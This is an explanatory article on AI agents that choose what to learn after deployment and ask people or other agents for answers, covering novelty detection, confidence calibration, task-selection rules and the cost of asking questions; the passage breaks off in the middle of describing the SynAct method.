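# AI agents that choose what to learn and ask people or other agents for the answers

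## What an agent needs in order to run its own learning

An AI agent is a system that takes actions toward a goal over many steps, such as a robot, a chatbot or a coding assistant. Most agents do their learning before they start work. Engineers decide what the agent should be able to do, collect examples, pay people to mark the right answers, train the agent and release it. It then stays the same until the engineers retrain it. Since about 2020, some researchers have tried to build agents that run this whole cycle themselves while they work. Such an agent finds a gap in what it can do, chooses what to learn, asks a person or another agent for the right answer, and learns from the answer.

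*AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a robot that greets hotel guests. The robot greets John by name because it has already learned to recognise him. Then a man walks in whose face matches nobody the robot has learned, so it welcomes him and asks his name. He answers "David", and the robot takes some pictures of him and uses them to learn to recognise him. The next time it sees David, it greets him by name.

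That encounter illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. Each guest is a *class*, one of the categories into which the robot sorts what its camera picks up. The name "David" is a *label*, which can be any answer, name, correction or score that indicates what the right output was, and David himself is the *labeller*. Detecting that his face belongs to none of the known classes is *novelty detection*, which much of the literature calls out-of-distribution detection. Adding David without retraining on every earlier guest is *incremental learning*. This is hard for neural networks because they store what they have learned about all the guests in the same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Adjusting the weights for David can therefore damage the network's ability to recognize John, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

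Agents built on large language models have a second place to keep what they learn. The *harness* is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour and can change without training: instructions, memory, tools, saved skills. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, write the state of a deployed agent as a pair, the weights θ and the lasting harness state M. After task number t the agent revises the pair from its history H of tasks, attempts and feedback:

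(θₜ, Mₜ) = U(θₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

An *update* is a lasting change to either half or both. Keeping a record is not enough. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes an agent that turns its experience into reusable procedures that later runs load, but excludes one that only appends to a log under fixed rules.

An agent can forget what it has learned even if its weights don't change. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent with frozen weights 50 training tasks in which it had to ask the user for missing details, then 50 in which it had all the details and needless questions lowered its score. Using one method, which rewrites a shared section of its instructions, the agent gained 15.5 percentage points on the first kind of task, then lost 13 of those points while training on the second.

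### The closed-world assumption

Ordinary machine learning assumes that every class the system meets in use also appeared in its training data, or Y_work ⊆ Y_train, where Y_train is the set of classes in training and Y_work is the set that can turn up in use. In a hotel, this assumption fails on the first day, because guests arrive who were not in the training data. A robot built on it cannot answer "none of these", so it would greet David, a new guest, as the known guest he most resembled.

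Collecting more data beforehand can't prepare an agent for everything it will meet. *Learning on the Job* (Liu, 2020) gives chatbots and self-driving cars as examples. Nobody can list in advance what these systems will meet, because people phrase requests in endless ways and odd objects keep turning up on roads. Whether something counts as a new class also depends on the agent's task. In *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021) imagine a system that has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens and then meets a tiger. The system can put the tiger in the existing class, but it would need a new class if its task were to tell species apart.

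Dropping the assumption does not by itself make learning autonomous. In what the literature calls open-world learning, the system flags unfamiliar inputs, people label them, and engineers start the retraining. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, define the further step, autonomous learning after deployment, by three things the agent does for itself:

1. It discovers its own learning tasks, which in their setting are the unfamiliar classes it runs into.
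2. It gets the labels from human co-workers or other agents.
3. It learns the new classes incrementally.

Their definition adds that the process involves no human engineers, though engineers still train the first model and write the program that asks the questions. In the paper's own experiment, which tested a method named PLDA on standard image collections, the program got its answers by looking up the label stored with each picture rather than by asking a person. This gave it an *oracle*, an idealised labeller who answers every question correctly at a fixed cost. The researchers took no part while the loop ran, but they had settled much of its behaviour in advance. They set by hand the score below which a picture counted as unfamiliar, tuning it until precision and recall on the unfamiliar pictures were similar. To do that they had to know already which pictures were unfamiliar, and a robot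 in a lobby has nobody to tell it. They also decided that a new class would count as well learned once it had 30 labelled examples.

### The SOLA framework

The hotel robot needs to do much more than learn faces, since it may also encounter a dog, a courier or a new lamp in the lobby. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues list all the parts such an agent needs in a framework called SOLA (self-initiated open-world continual learning and adaptation). SOLA has eight modules, and the robot can have a separate set for its main job, greeting, and for each supporting function, such as vision or speech.

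The *learner* builds the *model*, which recognises things while the robot works and flags any that fit no known class. A *knowledge base* stores what the robot learned from earlier learning tasks, a representation of its surroundings, and common-sense facts about the things in them.

When the model flags something new, the *relevance* module decides whether it matters to the job. The robot should ignore the lamp, even if it is new, because the robot doesn't need to greet lamps. Similarly, a self-driving car can ignore strange objects in shop windows. The *characteriser* then describes the new thing in terms the agent already has, by its type, its attributes or its likeness to something known. In the hotel example, a person with luggage is probably a guest, and a person without any is probably there to deliver something or do a job. The robot doesn't greet or learn about people without luggage.

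The *adaptor* turns the description into a plan. For a new guest, the robot says hello, asks the guest's name and takes pictures. For something that looks like a dog, it alerts a hotel employee, photographs the animal and asks the employee what it is. If the characteriser cannot characterise the thing at all, the adaptor uses a low-risk default. The greeting robot can do nothing, while a car slows down or stops. The adaptor also creates the learning task, so in SOLA it determines what the agent learns next. A *risk assessment* module assesses the risk of each response. Mistaking a known guest for a stranger may lead to a bad review for the hotel, while a similar mistake in a car can kill someone. The *interaction* module handles the questions and answers, using ordinary language with people and an agent language with other agents.

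The luggage rule shows how much the robot's learning depends on the middle step of this chain. If a porter had taken a guest's bags up, the guest would fail the test and the robot would never learn who he was, however good its face recognition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had done little work on characterisation and that it requires a great deal of prior knowledge. To make it manageable, they suggest that designers start from the possible responses, which are finite in most applications (a car can slow down, stop or swerve), and build only the detectors needed to choose among them.

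Liu and colleagues also describe a working system, a chatbot called CML that turns typed commands into software actions. The developer writes a few "seed commands" for each action, such as "switch off the light in X". If a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen" and the chatbot finds no match, it identifies the part of the command it can match and the known commands that come close, then offers a short list of possible meanings. The user picks one, and the chatbot stores "turn off the light in X" as a new seed command. It caps the number of questions to reduce the risk of annoying users, and asks them to rephrase when its guesses are poor.

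This example contains the whole loop on a small scale, and it is much easier than the lobby. CML treats every command it fails to match as relevant, so it needs no relevance module. It can learn new wordings for actions the developer has already supplied, but it can't learn new actions. Each update adds an entry to a list, and a developer can read and delete that entry. But the entry applies to every user, so one person's wrong choice affects everyone.

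### How it differs from neighbouring methods

Several older fields share parts of this loop. They differ mainly in who chooses the learning task and where the right answer comes from.

| Approach | Who chooses what to learn | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Engineers set the task and usually supply a fixed pool of examples; the learner picks which of them to have labelled | A labeller, often treated as an oracle |
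| Continual learning | Users or engineers hand over one task after another | Training data that comes with each task |
| User-led robot teaching | The user, who also decides how to teach it | The same user |
| Curiosity-driven robotics | The robot, following a reward it generates itself | The results of its own actions |
| Autonomous learning after deployment | The agent, when its work brings up something unfamiliar | A co-worker, another agent or the surroundings |

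Active learning is the easiest method to confuse with the hotel robot's, since both involve a machine choosing its questions. In the usual form of active learning, somebody has already gathered the pictures and decided that faces are the subject, whereas the hotel robot has to discover while working that there is a question to ask. Curiosity-driven robots can explore with no outside job to do, but the hotel robot's job is greeting, and novelty matters to it only where it affects that job.

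Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, use "active learning" more broadly, for any situation in which an agent looks for data instead of waiting to receive it, including exploration, curiosity and interaction with people. They also point out that the theory assumes an unbiased, consistent oracle, while labels from real people are biased and inconsistent.

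### Where the idea came from

The formal study of learning by asking goes back at least to *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), in which a learner tries to identify an unknown set by asking oracles questions. In one example, the unknown set is the rule for which poker hand beats which. The learner can show two hands and ask whether the first wins, or it can propose a whole rule and receive either "yes" or a pair of hands on which the rule fails.

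Angluin's results show how much the choice of question can matter. A learner that proposes N candidate rules one at a time may need N − 1 questions. If it may propose any rule, it can propose one that classifies each case as most of the remaining candidates do. Each time the proposal is wrong, the learner receives a counterexample that eliminates at least half of those candidates, so about log₂ N questions are enough. For a thousand candidates, that is roughly ten questions instead of 999. But Angluin doubted that a human expert could reliably judge a whole rule, and noted that a program might struggle to produce realistic cases, such as X-rays of possible tumours, for an expert to classify.

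The Never-Ending Language Learner, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, was designed to keep learning for years. It began reading the web in January 2010 and repeatedly retrained itself on what it had extracted. People gave it a starting set of categories and relations, with about a dozen labelled examples of each. It could also propose new relations, which people filtered before it began learning them.

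Langley (2020), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, argued that researchers had studied each of the necessary abilities alone but had not combined them in one system. *Learning on the Job*, in the same conference volume, gave the three-step definition that Kaymak and colleagues later tightened: discover new tasks, gather the training data, and learn incrementally without interrupting the work. Liu judged that the middle step had received the least attention, and suggested getting labels through trial and error, questions to users, and inference from what others do. For example, a car that cannot identify a black patch on the road can watch the car in front drive over it. The 2021 paper with the tiger described an agent with four components, and SOLA expanded the design to eight.

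### Which decisions the agent holds

An agent can be autonomous in some parts of its learning and not in others. Someone has to decide when learning starts, what the agent learns, who supplies the answer, who judges success, what method is used and whether the result is kept. Existing systems differ widely in which of these decisions they leave to the agent.

*GenericAgent* (2026) describes a language-model agent that chooses what to explore by consulting a tree of the skills it already has. It does not choose when to explore, because by default a timer sends it the same fixed prompt every six minutes. The robot in *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) picks which of eight manipulation tasks to practise, favouring feasible ones it has recently done badly at, and judges its own attempts from pairs of images. The tasks come from a library supplied to it, so it cannot practise any that the library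 lacks. In AutoRT, a robot data-collection system covered in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a language model proposes the tasks, a written "robot constitution" screens them for safety and for what the robot's body can do, and people supervise.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a system that proposes its own tasks, builds simulated environments to practise them in, generates its own training signals, and selects the learning method for each sub-task. The system makes nearly every decision on the list itself, but its process doesn't include asking a co-worker questions. The hotel robot makes far fewer of these decisions, because its designers decided that it should learn about guests and how, but it does ask questions. Choosing what to learn and asking other people for the answers are therefore separate abilities.

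An agent can get answers from more than one source. In the setting that Tan and colleagues study, the user chooses every task and comments once on the finished work. The agent then makes further attempts in private copies of the task and grades them itself, using the user's comment as a reference, so much of the feedback it learns from is its own. Deciding whether to keep an update is a separate step. Wei and colleagues still count a system as self-evolving if a person must approve each change before it takes effect, so an agent can run every earlier step of the loop and leave the approval to someone else.

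## Finding out what there is to learn and choosing among it

An agent starts its learning loop when it detects a gap in its knowledge. Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of novelty that can reveal such a gap. *Absolute novelty* is something the agent has never met in any setting, such as David's face in the hotel lobby. *Contextual novelty* is a familiar thing in a familiar setting where it almost never appears, such as a deer on a crowded city street. Formally, the agent knows both x and the context Q, and x appears in Q even though the probability P(x | Q) is very low.

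The distinction affects what the agent should learn. It needs a new class and a name for David, but it can already recognise deer, though it may lack a suitable response to one in traffic. A detector that only checks whether an input fits a known class will pass the deer as normal. An unusual input is not necessarily an absolute novelty. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive's salary, which is far from everyone else's at the company but is not unknown.

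### Measuring novelty

To detect absolute novelty, a system scores how unfamiliar a picture is. A neural network first turns the picture into a list of numbers, its *features*. The system then measures the distance from those features to each class it has learned and uses the smallest distance as the novelty score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system treats the picture as novel.

Ordinary straight-line distance works badly here, because the members of a class differ a lot on some features and very little on others. Pictures of one guest may vary widely in brightness and hardly at all in the spacing of the eyes, so a large difference in brightness means little and a small difference in eye spacing means a lot. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this by measuring each difference against the usual spread:

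MDᵢ(z) = √[(z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)]

Here z is the list of features of the new input, μᵢ is the average for class i, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much members of a class vary on each feature and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula simplifies to squaring the difference on each feature, dividing by that feature's variance, adding the results and taking the square root.

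Suppose a system has learned two classes, A with mean (0, 0) and B with mean (4, 0). In both classes, the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 4. The threshold is 3.

| New point | Straight-line distance to A | Mahalanobis distance to A | Mahalanobis distance to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 5 | √(0²/1 + 5²/4) = 2.5 | 4.7 | Known, class A |
| (−3.5, 0) | 3.5 | √(3.5²/1 + 0²/4) = 3.5 | 7.5 | Novel |

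The second point is novel, even though it is closer to class A in plain distance, because members of class A often vary by several units along the second feature but rarely along the first.

This method has trouble with inputs that are new but similar to what the system knows. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, took a network that had learned the 100 classes of one image collection and tested it on pictures from another collection with 10 different classes. The new pictures stood out only along the 120 directions in which the features varied most. Along the remaining directions, new and known pictures lay about equally far from the class means, and these directions added so much to the total distance that they hid the difference.

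Their remedy, the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, subtracts the distance to a single background distribution that they fit to all the training data without regard to class:

RMDᵢ(z) = MDᵢ(z) − MD₀(z)

Ren and colleagues leave out the square root, so a threshold of 3 on the plain distance would become 9 in their squared form. If both classes in the example have equally many members, the background has its mean at (2, 0) and variances of 5 and 4. The point (0, 5) then scores 6.25 − 7.05 = −0.8, and (−3.5, 0) scores 12.25 − 6.05 = 6.2. The second feature does not help to tell A from B, and its contribution of 6.25 to the first point's distance cancels completely. This helps when such features carry only noise, but it can also make the score miss points that are unusual in those features. The point (0, 50) is nothing like any example of either class, but it also scores −0.8.

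Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the image test just described, the relative form raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81, and on a genomics test from 0.53 to 0.69. The advantage shrinks or disappears with other networks. When Ren and colleagues further trained a large pre-trained vision model on the known classes, the plain distance did slightly better (0.94 against 0.93). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that on vision transformers, a common type of image network, the relative form barely helped or made detection worse. Kaymak and colleagues found the two nearly equal in their after-deployment setting, with average F-scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of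 78.7 for the relative form and 77.8 for the plain one.

How well a novelty score works depends more on the network's features than on the score's formula. A network learns features that separate the classes in its training data, and these may be useless for recognising anything else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. It told the three apart with 95% accuracy, but the features of pictures from an unfamiliar class overlapped heavily with those of a known one. Similarly, a robot that had learned to tell three guests apart by hair colour would mistake David for whichever guest had the same hair colour, and no choice of threshold would help. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared many vision models and also found that performance depends strongly on the features.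 It advises against basing deployment decisions on novelty scores alone.

### How language agents find gaps

A coding assistant may show gaps in its knowledge by failing repeatedly at the same thing, giving different answers when it tries again, or reporting low confidence. Measuring an input's distance from the nearest class would not work here, because the assistant does not sort its inputs into a fixed list of classes.

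Repeated failure is the most direct signal that an agent has something to learn. When GenericAgent, the language-model agent that explores on a timer, fails, it first makes a small correction based on the error message. If that fails, it must switch to a new strategy or search for missing information, and if that fails too, it stops and asks a person. This procedure depends on something outside the model, such as a crashed program or a failed test, to expose the failure, so it can miss a plausible wrong answer that produces no error message.

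An agent can measure disagreement between its own attempts without an outside check. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. Models were right 82–87% of the time when their ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, but only 41–65% when they followed four or more. Much of this gap reflects the difficulty of the questions. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy stayed strong for one model, became weak for two and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered most questions consistently and correctly.

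Disagreement still predicted wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did. Mehta tested both on 100 of the questions with three models. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, while the models' ratings of their own confidence out of 100 had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55, which is close to guessing. Combining the two was no better than using disagreement alone.

An agent that asked for help whenever its runs disagreed would often ask needlessly. Three runs of GPT-5 all agreed on 55% of the questions, and 88% of those answers were right. Mehta's figures imply that when the runs differed, the majority answer was still right about 70% of the time. The agent would also miss the errors it makes every time. Between 5.5% and 10% of the questions got consistent wrong answers, although on the hardest questions some of these were correct answers that the automatic scoring marked wrong.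 Consistent errors made up 61% of all errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate and consistent of the four models, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. If that pattern holds as models become more consistent, disagreement will reveal a smaller share of their mistakes. Rerunning a task also multiplies the computation it takes, and is safe only when the attempts have no lasting effects. Mehta's agents only searched and read documents, but an agent whose task included sending emails would send them again on every run.

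Asking a model to state its confidence takes less computation, since it requires only one extra question, but on current evidence the answers are badly inflated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

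| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These errors lean toward overconfidence, which is harmful in an agent that is supposed to notice its own gaps. Across all the ways of asking that Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 0.3. An agent that relied on such estimates would rarely ask about the things it gets wrong.

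Asking for the estimate at a different time does not solve the problem. Estimates made before the work started separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, against 0.51 to 0.58), but with only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewing agent becomes more confident because a finished solution looks plausible. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success beforehand because it needed an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy-looking patch, but the patch failed. Confidence usually fell during the work, but about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

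Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped more, cutting the share of failed tasks that received a confident estimate from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and a standard statistical correction applied afterwards gave far better calibrated estimates. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, which would make them more informative, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

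Other recent work also finds that agents are overconfident, but differs on how useful their confidence scores are for ranking cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of eliciting confidence and found that all of them overstated success. It still judges the scores useful for ranking cases by certainty, though Mehta's near-chance results do not support so favourable a conclusion. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found agents overconfident on average when they predicted their own scores on long specialised tasks. More reasoning made almost no difference, and the smallest model was the most overconfident.

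Correcting confidence estimates is harder for agents than for models that answer one question at a time, because the error changes during a run. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked an agent at every step how likely its final answer was to be right. Its estimates averaged 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, although few runs lasted that long. Averaging over all steps hid most of these errors. A single correction fitted to all steps fixed the early estimates but left the late ones almost as inflated as before. The agent's estimates also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

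An agent's confidence in each step is not enough to predict whether it will complete the whole task. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete a ten-step task about 35% of the time if errors are independent, but 90% of the time if they all occur in the same 10% of runs. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a run are correlated, so an agent can be well calibrated at every step and still badly misjudge its chance of completing the task.

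The builder of such an agent therefore needs records of how its past tasks actually turned out, to correct its stated confidence at each stage and to catch the errors it makes every time. Tests can supply some of these records, and people have to supply the rest.

### Choosing what to work on

An agent often finds more gaps in its knowledge than it has time to close. In principle it should follow the plan that yields the best knowledge for the least effort, including the effort of getting to the information. Even a robot that only maps air pollution has to consider how informative a measurement at each place would be, the journey there, and what it could measure on the way. Lopes and Montesano formalise the choice of plan as an optimisation problem and note that it is generally intractable, so practical systems use simpler rules.

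The relevance test in SOLA, by which the hotel robot ignores a new lamp, is one such rule. It filters out knowledge gaps unrelated to the robot's job but does not rank the rest. If the robot confuses two regular guests and also fails to understand a common request, both gaps are relevant, and the robot still has to choose between them.

### Practising what goes worst

FIND, the robot system in *Find Something You Can't Do*, orders its tasks by how badly they have been going. A robot arm works at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. The eight tasks form four pairs in which each task undoes the other, such as opening and closing the drawer. Robots that learn by practice usually need somebody to put the objects back after every attempt. FIND starts each attempt from whatever state the previous one left, and chooses a task in four steps:

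1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, examines a picture of the table and identifies which of the eight tasks are possible. With the drawer already open, for example, the robot can close it but cannot open it.
2. For each task i, the system computes the success rate pᵢ over the last 20 attempts.
3. It gives the task the weight wᵢ = max(ε, 1 − pᵢ). The small minimum ε keeps mastered tasks in occasional use, so that the system notices if the robot gets worse at them.
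4. It sets the weights of impossible tasks to zero, divides each remaining weight by their total, and draws a task at random with the resulting probabilities.

Suppose three tasks are possible and the robot has recently succeeded at them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4, so they receive about 7%, 36% and 57% of the practice. If the state of the table then rules out the third task, the first two receive about 17% and 83%.

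The same vision-language model judges each attempt from pictures taken before and after it. This judgment serves as the robot's reward and is added to the record that sets the weights. A false "success" would therefore reinforce a bad movement and reduce the practice that might correct it.

The judge therefore has to be accurate. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Terra, the judge used in the experiments, matched human labels on all 100 pairs of pictures, and four other models matched them on 95 to 98. (A judge with a 3% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right.) GPT-5.6 Terra was slightly less accurate at identifying possible tasks, at 96% on 100 scenes.

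Human assessors found that the robot's average success rate over the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. That is the mean of five training runs, with 20 attempts at each task at every checkpoint. The automatic judge's running figure ended at 70.4%, so a lenient judge does not explain the improvement. The robot improved markedly more slowly when the researchers removed the weighting. It also made less progress when they removed a safeguard that applies a learned correction to the robot's movements only if the system predicts a benefit. The choice of tasks therefore accounts for only part of the result.

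In one representative run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours and needed a person's help 30 times. In 21 of those cases it had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it could not separate objects, and in two an object had left its reach. The longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes.

Before the robot started, people wrote the list of tasks and the rules for when each is possible, and they recorded 50 demonstrations of each task. They also made sure that the robot had some ability at every task, which the weighting rule depends on. If the robot could never perform a task, the task's success rate would stay at zero and its weight at 1, the highest possible. The check for possible tasks might not catch this, because it considers whether the drawer is closed and not whether the arm is strong enough to open it. In the example above, an impossible fourth task would take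 42% of all practice, rising to 77% once the robot succeeded at each of the other three tasks 90% of the time.

### Practising where practice pays

*Learning progress* avoids this trap by ranking tasks according to how fast performance is changing. Lopes and Montesano describe a family of such measures, which estimate progress from how much recent data has improved the learner. A simple version compares the success rate over the latest attempts with the rate over the attempts before them:

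LPᵢ = |pᵢ(latest) − pᵢ(earlier)|

A task scores zero if the robot's performance on it isn't changing, either because the task is impossible or because the robot has mastered it. Because the rule uses the absolute value of the change, the robot also practices tasks at which it is getting worse. The table compares this rule with FIND's for three imagined tasks, each with 20 recorded attempts. Both rules give every task a weight of at least 0.02.

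| Task | Success, first 10 attempts | Success, latest 10 | Share of practice by lowest success | Share by learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 90% | 90% | 6% | 8% |
| Improving | 40% | 60% | 31% | 83% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 63% | 8% |

However, learning progress is harder to measure than success. With ten attempts in each half, chance typically shifts the difference between the two success rates by about 0.2 when the true rate is near 50%, which is as large as the improvement in the table. This matters for robots because they learn slowly. FIND's six-hour run gave each task an average of 57 attempts, fewer than three full windows of 20. The cruder rule makes better use of so little data, provided somebody has removed the impossible tasks from the list.

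The measure can also lead the agent to cut back on a task too soon. A task that takes 100 attempts to learn may show no progress in the first 20, which makes it look the same as an impossible one. The minimum weight ensures that the agent keeps practicing the task, but at 8% of its practice, it may take a long time to reach the point where progress begins. Asking a person is often quicker, since a single demonstration, or being told that a drawer is locked, can show whether the task is possible when many failed attempts have not.

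Learning progress also doesn't measure whether what the agent learns is useful for its job. The hotel robot could make excellent progress at telling lamps apart, even if its job never requires it. The agent therefore has to apply the relevance test first, then use learning progress to rank whatever passes.

### Goals the agent invents

In FIND the robot chooses only among tasks that people wrote down. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) discusses *autotelic* agents, which can set their own goals and learn to achieve them using their own learning signals. The idea comes largely from the study of children at play, who discover that they can make something happen and then try to do it again. Children also tend to avoid goals that are much too easy or much too hard, and so arrange their own course of learning. Learning progress is one way to give a machine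 a similar preference.

Sigaud and colleagues argue that an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for what people need, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose that agents still choose their own goals but let people influence the choice, either through how the agent represents possible goals or through how it picks among them. Their model is guided play, in which an adult steers a child's exploration without dictating each step. They list the abilities an agent would need to learn this way, including recognising when somebody is trying to teach and modelling what the teacher expects. None of the systems they reviewed had all of these abilities.

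Language models have made it much easier for an agent to invent goals, because a model can write a new task in plain words. *Find Something You Can't Do* cites Agentic Skill Discovery, a 2025 system in which a language model proposes tasks for a robot and writes the reward for each one, and a vision-language model checks the results. FIND instead uses a fixed list of tasks, partly to keep them within what the robot's underlying model can handle. A generated task may be beyond that model, so a system that invents tasks has to establish whether each one is possible and useful, and what would count as success.

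GenericAgent chooses its exploration tasks with the help of its skill tree, which groups skills into categories such as web automation and data processing and records how often the agent has used each one. When the agent has no exploration tasks waiting, it proposes some and scores each candidate t:

S(t) = 0.3·B + 0.2·D + 0.3·U + 0.2·I

B, for breadth, is high when the task belongs to a category with few skills. D, for depth, is high when the task would improve a skill that the agent uses often. The system computes both from the skill tree. The language model estimates U, the task's practical usefulness, and I, its novelty, each on a scale of 1 to 10. The resulting list must cover at least four categories.

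Suppose the average category holds four skills, and one candidate would add a skill to a category that has only one. The formula for breadth, 10 × (1 − 1/5), gives it 8 points. It gets 0 for depth because the skill is new, and the model rates it 6 for usefulness and 7 for novelty, for a total of 5.6. A second candidate would improve the agent's most-used skill, in a category that already has many skills. It gets 0 for breadth, 9.5 for depth, 9 for usefulness and 2 for novelty, for a total of 5.0. The agent would try the new skill first.

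None of the four terms measures how well the agent performs. GenericAgent can therefore spend its time on a skill it already performs perfectly, just because it uses that skill often. FIND, by contrast, needs a record of successes and failures to choose a task. Half of GenericAgent's total weight also comes from the model's own ratings of a task's usefulness and novelty. Language models overrate their own work so much that it would be risky to assume they rate their own ideas more accurately.

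GenericAgent has two partial safeguards. First, it writes a report on every exploration, including the failures, so that later planning can avoid the same dead ends. These reports substitute for a measure of learning progress, but they work only if the model reads them and draws the right conclusions. Second, the system checks its task scores against how often the agent uses the resulting skills. If a task scored above 8 but the agent used the skill fewer than three times in the next 30 days, the system cuts the weight of the term that contributed most to the score by 10%. If a task scored below 5 but the agent used the skill more than five times, the system raises that weight by 10%. The scoring therefore takes account of relevance to the job a month late, based on what the user turned out to need. GenericAgent's developers say they do not yet have enough long-term data to show that the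 adjustment works.

The two designs also differ in what a person can inspect beforehand. Anyone can read FIND's eight tasks and know everything the robot will practise. GenericAgent's model writes its own tasks, but it plans in one session and carries out the plan in the next, so somebody could read the list and remove tasks in between.

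## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

Suppose an agent that processes invoices is not sure which tax code to use for a supplier. There is a 5% chance its choice is wrong, and a wrong code takes somebody 30 minutes to fix. Asking a colleague takes two minutes but saves only 1.5 minutes on average (5% of 30 minutes), so the agent should go ahead without asking.

If the supplier will send five invoices and the agent remembers the answer, one question saves 7.5 minutes on average and is well worth two. The net benefit of asking is

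B = n × p × L − c

where n is the number of times the case comes up, p is the chance of an error each time, L is the loss from an error and c is the cost of the question. With these figures, asking pays from the second invoice onward. An agent that asks only in order to act now has to justify the question with n = 1, while an agent that asks in order to learn can count every later use. Kapoor and Horvitz (2007), in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, built the longer view into BusyBody, a program that learns to predict how costly it would be to interrupt its user. It weighs the cost of getting each new label against the label's long-term benefit.

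The figure of 7.5 minutes is correct only if the colleague replies and the reply is right. If the colleague is wrong 2% of the time and the agent follows the advice, each use saves only (5% − 2%) × 30 = 0.9 minutes. If the colleague is wrong more than 5% of the time, asking makes things worse, and an agent that remembers a wrong answer will repeat the error. The figure also depends on the agent remembering the answer. An agent that forgets it would have to ask five times, taking ten minutes to save 7.5. Finally, the figure is correct only if the agent would not have found out by itself. If it would have learned from a complaint about the first wrong invoice, asking could prevent only one error, and the question is again worth 1.5 minutes.

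The chance of an error, p, is the hardest of the four numbers to obtain because language-model agents are overconfident. An agent that estimates p at 1% when it is really 20% will value the question at 0.3 minutes instead of 6, and won't ask.

### How active learning picks its questions

Active learning has several rules for choosing which label to request next. The simplest, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the input whose label the learner is least sure of. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the learner gives to label i. Suppose the hotel robot has a blurred photograph that is equally likely to show either of two guests, and a clear one that it rates 80% likely to show the first guest. The entropies are 1 bit and 0.72 bits, so the robot asks about the blurred photograph, even though the receptionist can't identify the guest in it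 either.

*Query by committee* instead trains several models on the same examples and picks the input on which their answers differ most. This can avoid picking the blurred photograph, because the models may all give it the same even odds. But their answers may differ on something that doesn't affect the job, such as which courier is at the door when the robot treats all couriers alike.

A third family of rules estimates the *expected improvement*, which comes closest to the invoice calculation. For each input x, the learner considers every possible label y, works out how far its error would fall if it learned that label, and averages the results:

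EI(x) = Σ P(y | x) × [error now − error after learning (x, y)]

This is slow, because 1,000 photographs and 50 known guests require 50,000 trial updates. It also relies on the learner's own probabilities. If the robot is 99% sure that David is John, it expects to learn almost nothing by asking, so it gives a low score to the question it most needs to ask. The formula also doesn't account for a person who doesn't know the answer.

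### Asking about the decisions that change the outcome

Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, apply these ideas to the individual decisions within a task. They point out that a 17-step task may contain only one or two decisions that determine how it ends, so an expert who reviews the whole thing wastes most of the effort. Their system, SynAct, spends a fixed budget on the decisions that seem to matter most:

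1. The agent attempts each training task eight times, with some randomness in its choices.
2. The system finds points where several attempts were in the same situation but took different actions. It ignores any action that only one attempt took.
3. It scores each point by the mutual information between the action A and the final outcome O, which is I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A). This measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome.
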